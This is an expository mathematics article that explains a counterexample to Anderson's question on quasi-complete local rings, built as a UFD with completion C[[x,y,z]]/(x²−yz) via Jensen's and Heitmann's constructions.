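In dimension one the converse is true. Let R be a one-dimensional local domain whose completion is a domain. Since R̂ also has dimension one, its only prime ideals are zero and m̂. The contraction of m̂ is m, which is not zero, so R is weakly quasi-complete by Farley's criterion. Quasi-completeness and weak quasi-completeness coincide for one-dimensional local domains, so the following conditions on such a domain are equivalent:

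- it is quasi-complete;
- it is weakly quasi-complete;
- it is analytically irreducible.

Cahen and colleagues quote this result of Anderson's just before they state his question.

### The node and the cusp

Two plane curves, the node Y² = X² + X³ and the cusp Y² = X³, illustrate the one-dimensional criterion. For each curve, let R be the quotient of S by its equation. The elements of R are the rational functions on the curve that are defined at the origin.

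Assume that 2 is not zero in k. The nodal curve crosses itself at the origin, where its two branches have tangent lines Y = X and Y = −X. R is a domain, but its completion has the zero divisors Y − X√(1+X) and Y + X√(1+X), so R is not weakly quasi-complete.

We can write down a failing chain by using the slope t = Y/X as a coordinate. Dividing the equation of the curve by X² gives t² = 1 + X, so X = t² − 1 and Y = t(t² − 1). The curve passes through the origin twice, at t = 1 and at t = −1. Let I_n be the ideal of functions in R that vanish to order at least n at t = 1. These ideals form the chain (P + m̂^n) ∩ R, where P is the prime ideal generated by Y − X√(1+X).

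The ideals I_n have zero intersection, because a nonzero rational function of t vanishes only to finite order at t = 1. But each I_n contains the function

g_n = (t − 1)^n (t + 1) = X(t − 1)^(n−1).

To see that g_n lies in R, use t² = 1 + X to write (t − 1)^(n−1) as a + bt, where a and b are polynomials in X. Then g_n = aX + bY. The first three of these functions are

g_1 = X, g_2 = Y − X, g_3 = X² + 2X − 2Y.

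At t = −1, g_n vanishes only to order 1, because t − 1 equals −2 there. Every element of m² vanishes to order at least 2 at both points, so g_n is not in m², and therefore no I_n lies in m². As n grows, g_n becomes small along one branch but not the other.

If 2 = 0 in k, the two tangent lines coincide. The equation becomes (Y + X)² = X³, which describes a cusp in the coordinates X and Y + X.

On the cusp Y² = X³, the slope t = Y/X satisfies t² = X, so Y = tX = t³. The curve passes through the origin only at t = 0. The completion of R is kt²,t³, which consists of all power series in t without a term of degree 1. It is a domain because it lies inside kt, so R is quasi-complete for every field k.

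Anderson's description in terms of elements confirms this. Let f be a nonzero nonunit power series in the completion, and let d ≥ 2 be the degree of its lowest term. Let r be the sum of its terms of degree d and d + 1, which is a polynomial in t² and t³ and so lies in R. Since f − r has only terms of degree d + 2 or more, f/r has the form 1 + (terms of degree at least 2). This is a unit of the completion, so f is a unit times r. For the node, Y − X√(1+X) has no such factorization, because it is a nonzero zero divisor in R̂ and a unit times a nonzero element of R is never a zero divisor.

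The cusp is thus a quasi-complete ring that is neither complete nor a DVR. It is not complete because it contains only rational functions of t, and it is not a DVR because its maximal ideal (t²,t³) needs two generators.

### Two conditions for a counterexample

A counterexample to Anderson's question that is a domain must have dimension at least two. Ju and colleagues reduce the problem to finding a Noetherian local domain A with two properties:

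1. The generic formal fiber of A is trivial.
2. A has a prime element a such that A/aA is a one-dimensional domain that is not analytically irreducible.

By Farley's criterion, the first condition makes A weakly quasi-complete. By Anderson's one-dimensional criterion, the second gives A a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete, so A is not quasi-complete.

The completion of A/aA is Â/aÂ, so the second condition means that a is prime in A but not in Â. The equation of the node is such an element in S, but S fails the first condition. Anderson's two-dimensional ring of fractions of polynomials over Z₅ is quasi-complete, so it satisfies the first condition and fails the second.

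Every two-dimensional UFD A that is a counterexample satisfies both conditions. It satisfies the first because it is weakly quasi-complete. Suppose it violated the second, so that every prime element of A remained prime in Â. Let Q be a prime ideal of height one in Â. Its contraction to A is nonzero and has height one, so a single prime element a generates it. The ideal aÂ would then be a nonzero prime ideal inside Q, so it would equal Q. Every height-one prime of Â would therefore have a generator in A. Dividing a nonzero element of Â by such generators until only a unit remains would show that the element is a unit times an element of A. By Anderson's description, A would then be quasi-complete and not a counterexample.

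To satisfy the first condition, Rethlas used a theorem by David Jensen on UFDs with a given completion and generic formal fiber.

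## The counterexample, step by step

Ju and colleagues first choose a complete ring T with a non-principal height-one prime ideal Q. An existence theorem then gives a UFD A inside T whose completion is T and whose generic formal fiber is trivial. The trivial fiber makes A weakly quasi-complete, and they use Q to find a quotient of A that is not weakly quasi-complete.

### The complete ring T

Let T = Cx,y,z/(x² − yz), with maximal ideal M = (x,y,z)T. The equation x² = yz describes a cone, and T is the completion of the ring of rational functions on the cone that are defined at its vertex.

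T is easier to work with in two other variables, u and v. The substitution

x = uv, y = u², z = v²

satisfies the equation of the cone, so it defines a map from T to Cu,v. It turns every monomial in x, y and z into a monomial of even degree in u and v. Conversely, if a monomial in u and v has even degree, its exponents are both even or both odd. In the even case it is a product of powers of u² and v², and in the odd case there is one more factor uv. The image of T therefore consists of all power series in u and v whose terms have even degree.

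The map is also injective. Replacing x² by yz wherever possible puts any element of T in the form f(y,z) + x·g(y,z), where f and g are power series. Its image is f(u²,v²) + uv·g(u²,v²). The exponents of u and v are even in every term of f(u²,v²) and odd in every term of uv·g(u²,v²), so no terms cancel. If the image is zero, then f = g = 0.

We can therefore treat T as the ring of even power series in u and v. It is a domain because Cu,v is, and its residue field T/M is C. Its dimension is two, because Cx,y,z is a domain of dimension three and dividing by a nonzero nonunit lowers the dimension by one.

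T is also *Cohen–Macaulay*, meaning its depth equals its dimension. The depth of a Noetherian local ring is the length of the longest sequence of elements of the maximal ideal in which no element is a zero divisor modulo the earlier ones. It never exceeds the dimension. The sequence y, z in T has this property. The element y is not a zero divisor because T is a domain. Setting y = 0 leaves Cx,z/(x²), whose elements have the form p(z) + x·q(z). Multiplying such an element by z gives zero only if p and q are both zero, so z is not a zero divisor modulo y. T therefore has depth two.

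The power series in s and t whose coefficient of s is zero form a two-dimensional domain of depth one. In this ring st is not a multiple of t, because s is not in the ring. But the product of st with any element of the maximal ideal is a multiple of t, so every element of the maximal ideal is a zero divisor modulo t.

Finally, T has as many elements as C. An infinite string of binary digits can encode a complex number, and a power series is a countable list of complex numbers. Countably many strings can be interleaved into one, so there are no more power series than complex numbers. Rethlas's proof mentions only that C is uncountable, but Ju and colleagues point out that the equality relies on a special property of the cardinality of C. Not every uncountable field has this property. For example, if a field has ℵ_ω elements, where ℵ_ω is the smallest cardinality above ℵ_0, ℵ_1, ℵ_2 and so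 on, there are strictly more power series over the field than elements in it.

### A prime ideal that needs two generators

Let Q = (x,y)T. Setting x and y to zero leaves Cz, which is a domain, so Q is prime. It has height one because it lies strictly between (0) and M in a ring of dimension two. Q defines the line x = y = 0 on the cone. In the other variables this line is u = 0, and Q consists of the even power series divisible by u.

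The ideal Q is not principal. The relation x² = yz has only terms of degree two, so M/M² is a three-dimensional vector space over C with basis x, y, z. If a single element c generated Q, we could write x = rc and y = sc. Since c lies in M, only the constant terms of r and s matter modulo M², so x and y would both be constant multiples of c modulo M². This is impossible because x and y are linearly independent in M/M².

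Ju and colleagues deduce this independence from the fact that x and y lie outside M², which is not enough in general. In Cx, for example, x and x + x² both lie outside the square of the maximal ideal, but together they generate the principal ideal (x).

T is not a UFD, since height-one primes of a Noetherian UFD are principal. The equation x·x = y·z gives two different factorizations. The elements x, y and z are irreducible because each has degree two in u and v, while every term in a product of two nonunits of T has degree at least four. And x is not a unit times y or z, since x, y and z are linearly independent modulo M².

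### Jensen's corollary

Jensen (2006), in *Completions of UFDs with Semi-Local Formal Fibers*, determined when a complete local ring is the completion of a UFD whose generic formal fiber is a given set with finitely many maximal members. The theorem applies to complete rings with as many elements as their residue field. Corollary 2.4 covers fibers with a single maximal member.

Let B be such a complete ring and P a prime ideal of B. The corollary gives the exact conditions for the existence of a local UFD with completion B and a generic formal fiber that is local with maximal ideal P. If B is a field or a DVR, the condition is P = (0). Otherwise, all of the following must hold:

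- B has depth at least two.
- P is not the maximal ideal, and it contains every associated prime of B. An associated prime is a prime ideal that consists of all elements whose product with some fixed nonzero element is zero.
- P contains no nonzero element of the prime subring, which is the subring generated by 1.
- P contains every prime ideal J of height greater than one for which B_J has depth one. Here B_J is the local ring obtained from B by making every element outside J invertible.

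The counterexample uses B = T and P = (0). T has depth two and as many elements as its residue field. The zero ideal is not maximal in T, contains no nonzero element of the prime subring, and is the only associated prime because T is a domain. The only prime ideal of T with height greater than one is M, and T_M is T itself, which has depth two, so there is no ideal J for P to contain.

There is therefore a local UFD A whose completion is T and whose generic formal fiber contains only the zero ideal. By Farley's criterion, A is weakly quasi-complete. It has dimension two, like its completion.

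An earlier theorem by Susan Loepp, which Jensen generalized, would not have been enough, because it requires P to be nonzero.

For P = (0), the condition on J can fail even when B is a domain. Jensen discusses an example suggested by the algebraist Raymond Heitmann, the ring Cs²,s³,st,t,w, which adds a third variable w to the ring of power series in s and t with no s term. The ideal J = (s²,s³,st,t) has height two, but the localization at J has depth one. The ring is the completion of some UFD, but the generic formal fiber of any such UFD contains J, so by Farley's criterion none of them is weakly quasi-complete.

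### How A sits inside T

The most obvious ring with completion T is C[x,y,z]/(x² − yz), localized at the origin. It cannot serve as A because it is not a UFD, since x² = yz gives two different factorizations of the same element, and because its generic formal fiber is not trivial.

To find a nonzero member of the fiber, take the curve v = e^u − 1. Let P be the set of elements of T that become zero when we substitute e^u − 1 for v. It is a prime ideal, since the substitution maps T into the domain Cu. P contains the nonzero element

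(v − e^u + 1)(−v − e^(−u) + 1).

Changing the signs of u and v only swaps the factors of this product, so the product has no terms of odd degree and is in T. But no nonzero polynomial in u and v vanishes on the whole curve, because e^u is transcendental over C(u). The contraction of P to the localized polynomial ring is therefore zero.

By contrast, every height-one prime of T has a nonzero contraction to A. In other words, for every formal curve through the vertex of the cone, including this exponential one, A contains a nonzero function that vanishes on that curve.

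Since A is a UFD, it cannot contain all three of x, y and z, or even three elements X, Y and Z that are congruent to them modulo M² and satisfy X² = YZ. Such an X would not be in M², so it would not be a product of two nonunits of A. In a UFD this makes X prime, so X would divide Y or Z. But then y or z would be a constant multiple of x modulo M².

A contains elements arbitrarily close to x, y and z, because T is its completion. The equation X² = YZ has the solution (x, y, z) in T, but A has no solution near it. This is how A can be a UFD even though T is not.

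### The quotient that fails

Let q = Q ∩ A. This prime ideal of A is nonzero because the generic formal fiber of A is trivial, so it has height one, like Q. Since A is a UFD, q = aA for some prime element a of A.

The element a is not prime in T. Since a lies in Q, the ideal aT is contained in Q. Because aT is nonzero and Q has height one, aT could be prime only if it equaled Q, which is impossible because Q is not principal.

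T/aT, the completion of A/aA, therefore has zero divisors. A/aA is a domain because a is prime in A, and it has dimension one. By Anderson's criterion for one-dimensional domains, the quotient A/aA is not weakly quasi-complete, so A is not quasi-complete.

The generators of Q illustrate two ways in which zero divisors can arise in T/aT:

- Setting x = 0 leaves Cy,z/(yz). The plane x = 0 meets the cone in two lines, y = 0 and z = 0, and the functions y and z are nonzero but have product zero.
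- Setting y = 0 leaves Cx,z/(x²). The plane y = 0 touches the cone along a single line, which counts twice, and x is a nonzero function whose square is zero.

In terms of u and v, x = uv vanishes to order 1 on each of the lines u = 0 and v = 0, while y = u² vanishes to order 2 on u = 0.

Every other nonzero element of Q has at least one of these two defects. Each such element can be written as u^k·g, where k ≥ 1 and g is not divisible by u. If k = 1, all terms of g have odd degree, so g has no constant term and the element vanishes on a second curve. For example, x + y = u(v + u) also vanishes on the line v = −u. If k ≥ 2, the element vanishes at least twice on the line u = 0. So no element of T vanishes exactly once on this line and nowhere else. Jensen's corollary does not determine which defect the element a has.

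### The failing chain in A

We can also write down a chain of ideals for which A fails the condition. Let m be the maximal ideal of A, and let

I_n = (Q + M^n) ∩ A.

Setting x = y = 0 restricts an element of T to the line defined by Q and gives a power series in z. The element lies in Q + M^n exactly when z^n divides this series. So I_n consists of the functions in A that vanish to order at least n at the vertex when restricted to the line. The failing chain in the localized polynomial ring S had the same form, with the curve Y = φ(X) in place of the line.

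By the same argument as in the proof of Farley's criterion, the intersection of the ideals I_n is Q ∩ A, which equals aA.

**The condition fails for k = 2.** Quasi-completeness would require some I_n to lie in aA + m². For any n ≥ 2, A contains elements r_n and s_n congruent to x and y, respectively, modulo M^n, because T is the completion of A. Both are in I_n, because x and y are in Q. Modulo M² they equal x and y, so the image of I_n in M/M² is two-dimensional. But the image of aA + m² consists of the constant multiples of a, so its dimension is at most one. Therefore I_n is not contained in aA + m² for any n ≥ 2, and neither is the larger ideal I_1.

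This argument uses only that Q ∩ A is principal and that x and y are independent modulo M². It does not use the one-dimensional criterion or the fact that T/aT has zero divisors. It works because r_n and s_n converge to x and y, which cannot both lie in A. If they did, both would be multiples of a and therefore dependent modulo M².

The chain does not contradict the weak quasi-completeness of A, because its intersection, aA, is not zero. Its image in A/aA has zero intersection and shows that A/aA is not weakly quasi-complete.

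### Why A has to be a UFD

A ring's completion and generic formal fiber do not determine whether it is quasi-complete. T is a complete local domain, so its completion is T and its generic formal fiber is trivial, as for A. But T is quasi-complete by Chevalley's theorem. The corresponding chain in T is Q + M^n, whose intersection is Q. This chain satisfies the condition for every k because Q + M^k is one of its ideals.

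A and T differ in the contraction of Q. The contraction to T is Q itself, which is generated by x and y, but the contraction to A must be principal because A is a UFD. Multiples of a single element cannot approximate both x and y.

A third ring with the same completion behaves in the opposite way to A. Loepp and Rotthaus (2002), in *On the completeness of factor rings*, constructed local domains with a given completion for which every quotient by a nonzero ideal is complete. They also prescribed a single maximal member p of the generic formal fiber. Their theorem applies to complete local domains that contain the integers and have a residue field at least as large as the real numbers, provided that p is not the maximal ideal and the localization at p is regular. (A one-dimensional local ring is regular exactly when it is a DVR.)

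T satisfies these conditions with p = Q. Its residue field is C, and z is a unit in the localization T_Q, so y = x²/z and x alone generates the maximal ideal of T_Q. The theorem therefore gives a domain A′ with completion T such that Q ∩ A′ = 0. By Farley's criterion, A′ is not weakly quasi-complete, but all its quotients by nonzero ideals are complete and hence quasi-complete. A, by contrast, is weakly quasi-complete, but its quotient by some nonzero ideal is not weakly quasi-complete.

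### The general argument

The cone is only one example. If a weakly quasi-complete Noetherian local ring is a UFD but its completion is not, then the ring is not quasi-complete.

To prove this, let A now be any such ring, with completion Â. Since A is weakly quasi-complete, its generic formal fiber is trivial, so Â is a domain.

1. Some height-one prime Q of Â is not principal. Otherwise, take any element p of Â that is not a product of two nonunits and is neither zero nor a unit. It would lie in a prime ideal of height one, and p would be a unit times the generator of this ideal, so p would be prime. Every nonzero nonunit of a Noetherian domain is a product of such elements, so Â would be a UFD.
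2. The contraction Q ∩ A is nonzero because the fiber is trivial, so it has height one. Since A is a UFD, Q ∩ A = aA for a prime element a.
3. If A were quasi-complete, Q would have a set of generators in A, by Anderson's description of quasi-complete rings in terms of ideals of the completion. All these generators would lie in Q ∩ A and so be multiples of a. Then Q would equal aÂ, but Q is not principal.

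Jensen's corollary gives many rings of this kind. For a complete domain and P = (0), the conditions on associated primes and the prime subring hold automatically, except for the requirement that P not be maximal. Jensen remarks that the condition on J also holds automatically in rings that satisfy Serre's condition (S₂), which include all Cohen–Macaulay rings. So a complete Cohen–Macaulay local domain is the completion of a counterexample to Anderson's question if it has dimension at least two, has as many elements as its residue field, and is not a UFD.

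One such domain is Cx,y,z,w/(xy − zw), which has dimension three. Its ideal (x,z) is a height-one prime that needs two generators. Adding d new variables to T gives a Cohen–Macaulay domain of dimension d + 2 in which (x,y) is still a nonprincipal prime of height one, so counterexamples exist in every dimension from two upward.

The condition on the number of elements excludes some otherwise similar rings. If T had rational instead of complex coefficients, the residue field would be countable but the power series ring would not, so the corollary would not apply. Jensen needs the condition to construct the UFD.

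A weakly quasi-complete local UFD A is quasi-complete exactly when each of its prime elements remains prime in the completion Â. If A is quasi-complete, then so is A/aA for every prime element a. The completion of A/aA is then a domain, so a is prime in Â. The converse follows from the earlier argument for two-dimensional UFDs, which works in any dimension. So a counterexample can also have a UFD as its completion, if one of its prime elements becomes a product of several primes in the completion.

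## How Jensen's theorem builds the ring

The proof of Jensen's corollary shows that the ring A exists by constructing it. The construction starts with the rational numbers inside T and adds elements of T in a very long series of steps. Every intermediate ring is a UFD with fewer elements than T, and A is the union of these rings.

### From Lech to Jensen

Christer Lech asked which complete local rings are completions of domains. He proved in *A Method for Constructing Bad Noetherian Local Rings* (1986) that a complete local ring T with maximal ideal M is the completion of a local domain exactly when

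- M is not an associated prime of T, unless M = (0), and
- no nonzero element of the prime subring is a zero divisor in T.

Both conditions are necessary because completion is flat, so a nonzero element of a domain cannot become a zero divisor in the completion. Lech showed that they are also sufficient. For example, C⟦x,z⟧/(x²) is the completion of a domain, even though x² = 0 in it. Its maximal ideal is not an associated prime because it contains z, which is not a zero divisor.

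Heitmann (1993) answered the same question for UFDs in *Characterization of completions of unique factorization domains*. A complete local ring is the completion of a UFD exactly when it is a field, a DVR, or a ring of depth at least two that meets Lech's second condition. The depth condition is necessary because completion preserves depth, and a local UFD that is neither a field nor a DVR has depth at least two. Such a UFD has dimension at least two, so its quotient by a prime element is a domain but not a field. The quotient therefore has depth at least one, and the depth of the UFD is one greater. The complete ring need not be a UFD, or even a domain.

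In the same paper, Heitmann constructed local UFDs that are not catenary. In such a ring, two chains of prime ideals with the same ends can have different lengths even when no further prime can be inserted into either. Algebraists still use the method to build such rings. Loepp and Simpson's *Noncatenary splinters in prime characteristic* (2024) adapts it to rings in which a prime number is zero, and *Completions of Extremely Noncatenary Noetherian UFDs* (2025) also uses it.

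Loepp's *Constructing local generic formal fibers* (1997) added control over the generic formal fiber. Let T be a complete local domain of dimension at least two that satisfies Serre's condition (S₂) and has as many elements as its residue field. Let C be a finite set of nonzero, nonmaximal prime ideals of T, with none inside another and none containing a nonzero element of the prime subring. Loepp proved that some local UFD has completion T and a generic formal fiber whose maximal members are exactly the primes in C.

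In 2004 Charters and Loepp proved a similar theorem for domains that need not be UFDs, without the condition on the number of elements. Their theorem does not help with Anderson's question because, for a complete domain T and a trivial fiber, the ring it gives could be T itself.

Jensen combined this theorem with Heitmann's. Most of the construction is Loepp's, but Jensen weakened the assumptions of one lemma, which puts a nonzero element into a prime ideal outside the fiber. T no longer had to be a domain or satisfy (S₂), and the chosen primes could include zero.

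Jensen also proved that the remaining conditions are necessary. The least obvious one concerns prime ideals J of height greater than one for which T_J has depth one. Suppose that T is a domain with such a J, and that some UFD A has completion T and a trivial generic formal fiber. Let r be a nonzero element of J ∩ A. Since T_J has depth one, J is an associated prime of T/rT, so J ∩ A is an associated prime of A/rA. In a UFD such primes are principal, so J ∩ A = bA for some b. Every height-one prime of T inside J has a nonzero contraction contained in bA, so it contains b. This is a contradiction, because J contains infinitely many height-one primes and only finitely many of them can contain b.

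### A test for the completion

Let A be a subring of a complete local ring T, and suppose that m = M ∩ A is its only maximal ideal. We do not assume that A is Noetherian. Fleming, Ji and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling the Dimensions of Formal Fibers of a Unique Factorization Domain*, use a test of Heitmann's, by which A is Noetherian and has completion T if

- every element of T is congruent modulo M² to an element of A, and
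- IT ∩ A = I for every finitely generated ideal I of A.

By faithful flatness, every Noetherian local ring and its completion satisfy the second condition.

The proof of the test starts with the first condition, which implies that m contains finitely many elements whose classes span M/M². These elements generate M in T by Nakayama's lemma, a standard result about local rings, and they generate m in A by the second condition. Hence M^n = m^nT for every n. Since every element of T is the sum of an element of A and an element of M, every element of M^n is the sum of an element of m^n and an element of M^(n+1). Repeating this step shows that every element of T is congruent to an element of A modulo each power of M. The second condition, applied to m^n, gives M^n ∩ A = m^n. So A/m^n and T/M^n are the same ring for every n, and the completion of A is T.

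To see that A is Noetherian, let I be any ideal of A. Since T is Noetherian, finitely many elements of I generate IT. Let I_0 be the ideal they generate in A. Then I ⊆ I_0T ∩ A = I_0, so I = I_0.

From here on, T is again the ring C⟦x,y,z⟧/(x² − yz). The construction of A has three kinds of tasks:

1. For every residue class in T/M², put one of its elements into A.
2. For every finitely generated ideal I of A and every c in IT ∩ A, make sure that c lies in I.
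3. For every height-one prime of T, put one of its nonzero elements into A.

The first two tasks ensure that T is the completion of A. The third makes the generic formal fiber trivial, because every nonzero prime ideal of T contains a prime ideal of height one. The construction must do all this while preserving unique factorization.

### N-subrings

Heitmann's solution was to work with small UFDs that satisfy a few extra conditions. Write |S| for the number of elements of a set S. An *N-subring* of a complete local ring T is a UFD R inside T whose only maximal ideal is M ∩ R and which satisfies the following conditions:

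1. |R| is at most the larger of ℵ_0 and |T/M|, with equality only if T/M is countable.
2. R ∩ P = (0) for every associated prime P of T.
3. If t in T is not a zero divisor and P is an associated prime of T/tT, then P ∩ R has height at most one in R.

R does not have to be Noetherian.

For our ring T, the first condition means that R has fewer elements than C. The second always holds because T is a domain. Since T is Cohen–Macaulay, the primes in the third condition are the height-one primes of T. R is a UFD, so its height-one primes are principal, and the third condition requires every height-one prime of T to contract either to zero or to an ideal pR generated by a prime element p.

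This condition is enough to complete task 2 for principal ideals. Let p be a prime element of R, and let P be a height-one prime of T that contains p. Then P ∩ R contains pR and has height at most one, so it equals pR. Any element of R that is a multiple of p in T lies in P ∩ R, so it is a multiple of p in R. Cancelling one prime factor at a time extends this to every nonzero d in R, so dT ∩ R = dR.

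The field Q of rational numbers is an N-subring of T, and the construction starts there. (Elsewhere, Q is the prime ideal (x,y)T, so from now on we write ℚ for the rational numbers.)

### Adding one element

Let R be an N-subring of T. Its *test primes* are the zero ideal and the height-one primes of T that contain a nonzero element of R. An element t of T is *generic* over R if, for every test prime q, the image of t in T/q is transcendental over R/(R ∩ q), meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with coefficients in that ring.

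If t is generic, then R[t], localized at M ∩ R[t], is again an N-subring:

- It is a UFD. Since zero is a test prime, t is transcendental over R, so R[t] is a polynomial ring over a UFD. Localizing preserves unique factorization. Each prime element p of R stays prime, because R[t]/(p) is a polynomial ring over the domain R/pR.
- It satisfies the third condition. Let P be a height-one prime of T. If P ∩ R = pR for a prime element p, then P is a test prime. A polynomial in t that lies in P must have all its coefficients in pR, because t is generic, so P ∩ R[t] is generated by p. If P ∩ R = (0), then P ∩ R[t] corresponds to a prime ideal of K[t], where K is the fraction field of R, so its height is at most one.
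- It is small enough, since it is countable if R is finite or countable, and otherwise it has as many elements as R.

Tasks 1 and 3 require generic elements in particular places. An element t is not generic if it lies in a forbidden coset r + q, where q is a test prime and the image of r in T/q is algebraic over R/(R ∩ q). Each nonzero element of R lies in only finitely many height-one primes, so an infinite R has at most |R| test primes. Each test prime gives at most |R| polynomials, each with finitely many roots. So there are at most |R| forbidden cosets, which is fewer than |C|.

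Now let J be an ideal of T that is not contained in any test prime, and let u be any element of T. Then the coset u + J contains a generic element. To find it, let b_1, ..., b_n generate J, and consider the elements

t_s = u + sb_1 + s²b_2 + ... + s^n b_n

for all complex numbers s. For t_s to lie in a forbidden coset r + q, s must be a root of the polynomial (u − r) + b_1X + ... + b_nX^n over T/q. This polynomial is not constant, because q does not contain all the b_i, so it has at most n roots. Different complex numbers remain different in T/q, so each forbidden coset rules out at most n values of s. Fewer than |C| cosets cannot rule out all complex numbers.

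For task 1, we take J = M², which is not contained in any test prime because no test prime is maximal. The coset u + M² then contains a generic element, which we add to R. For task 3, let P be a height-one prime of T. If R already contains a nonzero element of P, there is nothing to do. Otherwise P is neither a test prime nor contained in one, so we take J = P and u = 0 and add a generic element of P to R.

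For other complete rings T, the test primes include all associated primes of the quotients T/rT with r in R. If T had depth one, M would be one of these primes and task 1 would fail, so the construction needs depth two.

For example, we can start with ℚ and add y and then z, which gives the ring ℚ[y,z] localized at the origin. We cannot add x next, because x² = yz makes x algebraic over this ring. But M² contains an element e for which w = x + e is generic, so we can add w instead. This puts an element of the residue class x + M² into the ring without the relation x² = yz.

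### Closing up an ideal

The ring that now contains y, z and w does not satisfy the second condition of the test. Every product of two of the elements x, y, z is a multiple of y or z, since x² = yz, so we can write e = yf + zg with f and g in T. Then

w² = x² + (w + x)e = y·(z + (w + x)f) + z·(w + x)g,

so w² lies in the ideal that y and z generate in T. But y, z and w are independent variables in the smaller ring, so w² is not in the ideal (y,z) there. We have to add coefficients x_1 and x_2 with w² = x_1y + x_2z.

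In general, let I = (y_1, y_2) be an ideal of an N-subring R, and let c be an element of R with

c = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2

for some x_1 and x_2 in T. (These four elements have no connection with the variables x and y.) If y_1 and y_2 have a common factor d in R, then c is a multiple of d in T and hence in R, so we can divide the equation by d. We may therefore assume that no prime element of R divides both y_1 and y_2. If one of the two is zero, the other is then a unit and c is already in I, so we also assume that neither is zero. No test prime contains both of them, because its contraction would be generated by a common prime factor.

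The coefficients are not unique, since for any t in T we can replace x_1 by x_1 + ty_2 and x_2 by x_2 − ty_1. If a test prime q does not contain y_2, values of t that differ modulo q give values of x_1 that differ modulo q, so x_1 is algebraic modulo q only when t lies in one of |R| cosets of q. The same holds for x_2 if q does not contain y_1. By the argument for generic elements, we can choose t so that x_1 is transcendental modulo every test prime that does not contain y_2, and x_2 is transcendental modulo every test prime that does not contain y_1.

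The obvious next step would be to pass to R[x_1, x_2], but this ring need not be a UFD. Suppose a prime element p of R divides c and y_2. Then p divides x_1y_1, but it does not divide y_1, so p can stay prime only if x_1/p is also in the ring. Heitmann's construction uses a larger ring:

B = B_1 ∩ B_2, where B_1 = R[x_1, 1/y_2] and B_2 = R[x_2, 1/y_1].

B contains x_1, because x_1 = (c − x_2y_2)/y_1, and it contains x_2 for the same reason. B is also contained in T. An element of B has the form g/y_2^i = h/y_1^j with g and h in T, so y_1^j·g = y_2^i·h. No height-one prime of T contains both y_1 and y_2, so y_2 is not a zero divisor modulo y_1^j. Therefore h is a multiple of y_1^j, and h/y_1^j is in T.

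The following proof that B is a UFD is a simplified version of one in an appendix of Ju and colleagues' preprint. (Archon's Lean proof uses a criterion of Kaplansky's instead.)

1. B_1 and B_2 are UFDs, because they are polynomial rings over R with one element inverted.
2. Every prime factor p of y_1 is prime in B. It is prime in B_1 and a unit in B_2. If p divides a product of two elements of B, it divides one of them, say f, in B_1. Then f/p lies in B_1, and it lies in B_2 because p is a unit there. So f/p is in B. The same argument works for the prime factors of y_2.
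3. If we invert y_1y_2, B becomes R[x_1, 1/(y_1y_2)], because x_2 = (c − x_1y_1)/y_2. This is again a polynomial ring with an element inverted, so it is a UFD.
4. Now take a nonzero element of B. The prime factors of y_1y_2 divide it only finitely often, since B_1 and B_2 are UFDs. Divide them all out and factor the rest in the ring from step 3. Multiplying or dividing each factor by suitable prime factors of y_1y_2 gives an element of B that none of them divides. Such a factor is also prime in B, because the prime factors of y_1y_2 can be cancelled from any equation that shows it dividing a product. So every nonzero nonunit of B is a product of primes.

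Localizing B at M ∩ B gives a UFD S in which c is in the ideal generated by y_1 and y_2. The choice of t ensures that S is an N-subring and that prime elements of R stay prime in S.

For an ideal with more than two generators, Fleming and colleagues work by induction. Suppose c = t_1y_1 + ... + t_ny_n. After removing common factors, they change t_n by multiples of y_1, ..., y_(n−1) until it is generic, then add it to R. Then c − t_ny_n lies in the enlarged ring and is a combination of the other n − 1 generators.

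### Recursion past infinity

There are |C| residue classes in T/M² and at most |C| height-one primes in T, since finitely many elements generate each prime. An ordinary sequence of steps, numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., is too short for so many tasks. Transfinite recursion continues the sequence past all the finite numbers with a step ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The steps are *well-ordered*, meaning that every nonempty set of them has a first member. So if any step failed, there would be a first one that failed. We can rule this out by showing that each step succeeds if all earlier ones did.

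Most steps have an immediate predecessor, and the construction takes the ring from that step and completes the next task. A step without an immediate predecessor, such as ω, is a *limit step*, and its ring is the union of all earlier rings. This union is a UFD because prime elements stay prime throughout the construction, so an element's prime factorization in the first ring that contains it is still a prime factorization in every later ring.

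The union also satisfies the third condition on N-subrings. Suppose a height-one prime P of T contains a prime element p of the union and another element b of the union. Both elements are in some earlier ring, where P contracts to an ideal generated by a single prime element. That generator must be p times a unit, so b is a multiple of p.

Task 2 is done in rounds because each new element creates new ideals to close up. The first round starts with an N-subring R_1 and covers all pairs (I,c), where I is a finitely generated ideal of R_1 and c is in IT ∩ R_1. If R_1 is infinite, there are only |R_1| such pairs. Closing them up one by one gives an N-subring R_2 in which every such c lies in the ideal generated by I. The next round does the same for R_2, and so on. The union R of R_1, R_2, R_3, ... has as many elements as R_1. If I is a finitely generated ideal of R and c is in IT ∩ R, then some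 R_n contains both c and a finite set of generators of I. The next round puts c in the ideal those generators generate in R_(n+1), so c is in I.

The rings must also stay small, so the tasks are ordered so that each has fewer than |C| predecessors. Each step adds few elements, so the number of elements in each ring is at most ℵ_0 or the number of earlier steps, whichever is larger. This is always less than |C|, so another generic element can always be chosen. If the continuum hypothesis is true, all the intermediate rings are countable, but the proof does not need the hypothesis. The final union A has |C| elements, which is too many for an N-subring.

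### Why T must be no larger than its residue field

The search for a generic element works as long as there are fewer than |T/M| forbidden cosets, so the construction can take about |T/M| steps. This is enough for task 1 whenever the residue field is infinite, since T/M² then has only |T/M| elements. Heitmann's theorem therefore needs no condition on the size of T. Task 3 may require a step for each of |T| prime ideals, so Jensen assumes that |T/M| = |T|.

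If T were ℚ⟦x,y,z⟧/(x² − yz), its residue field would be countable. Heitmann's construction would still produce a countable UFD with completion T, because another of his lemmas, which uses the completeness of T, makes it possible to avoid countably many cosets. But the generic formal fiber of a countable ring with this completion is never trivial, by the same count of height-one primes that Anderson used for polynomial rings over countable fields.

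### How explicit A is

Nobody can write down the elements of A. The construction needs a well-ordering of a set as large as C, and the axiom of choice guarantees that one exists but does not describe it. The usual axioms of set theory cannot prove, for any formula, that it defines a well-ordering of C. The construction also picks a generic element at each step, and one well-ordering of T is enough for all of these picks, since we can always take the first suitable element. A different well-ordering may give a different ring.

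Every step adds independent transcendental elements to the fraction field, so the fraction field of A consists of rational functions over ℚ in uncountably many independent variables. The only algebraic numbers in A are therefore the rational ones. A contains elements congruent to √2 and to i modulo M², but not √2 or i themselves. So A contains no copy of C, even though its residue field is C.

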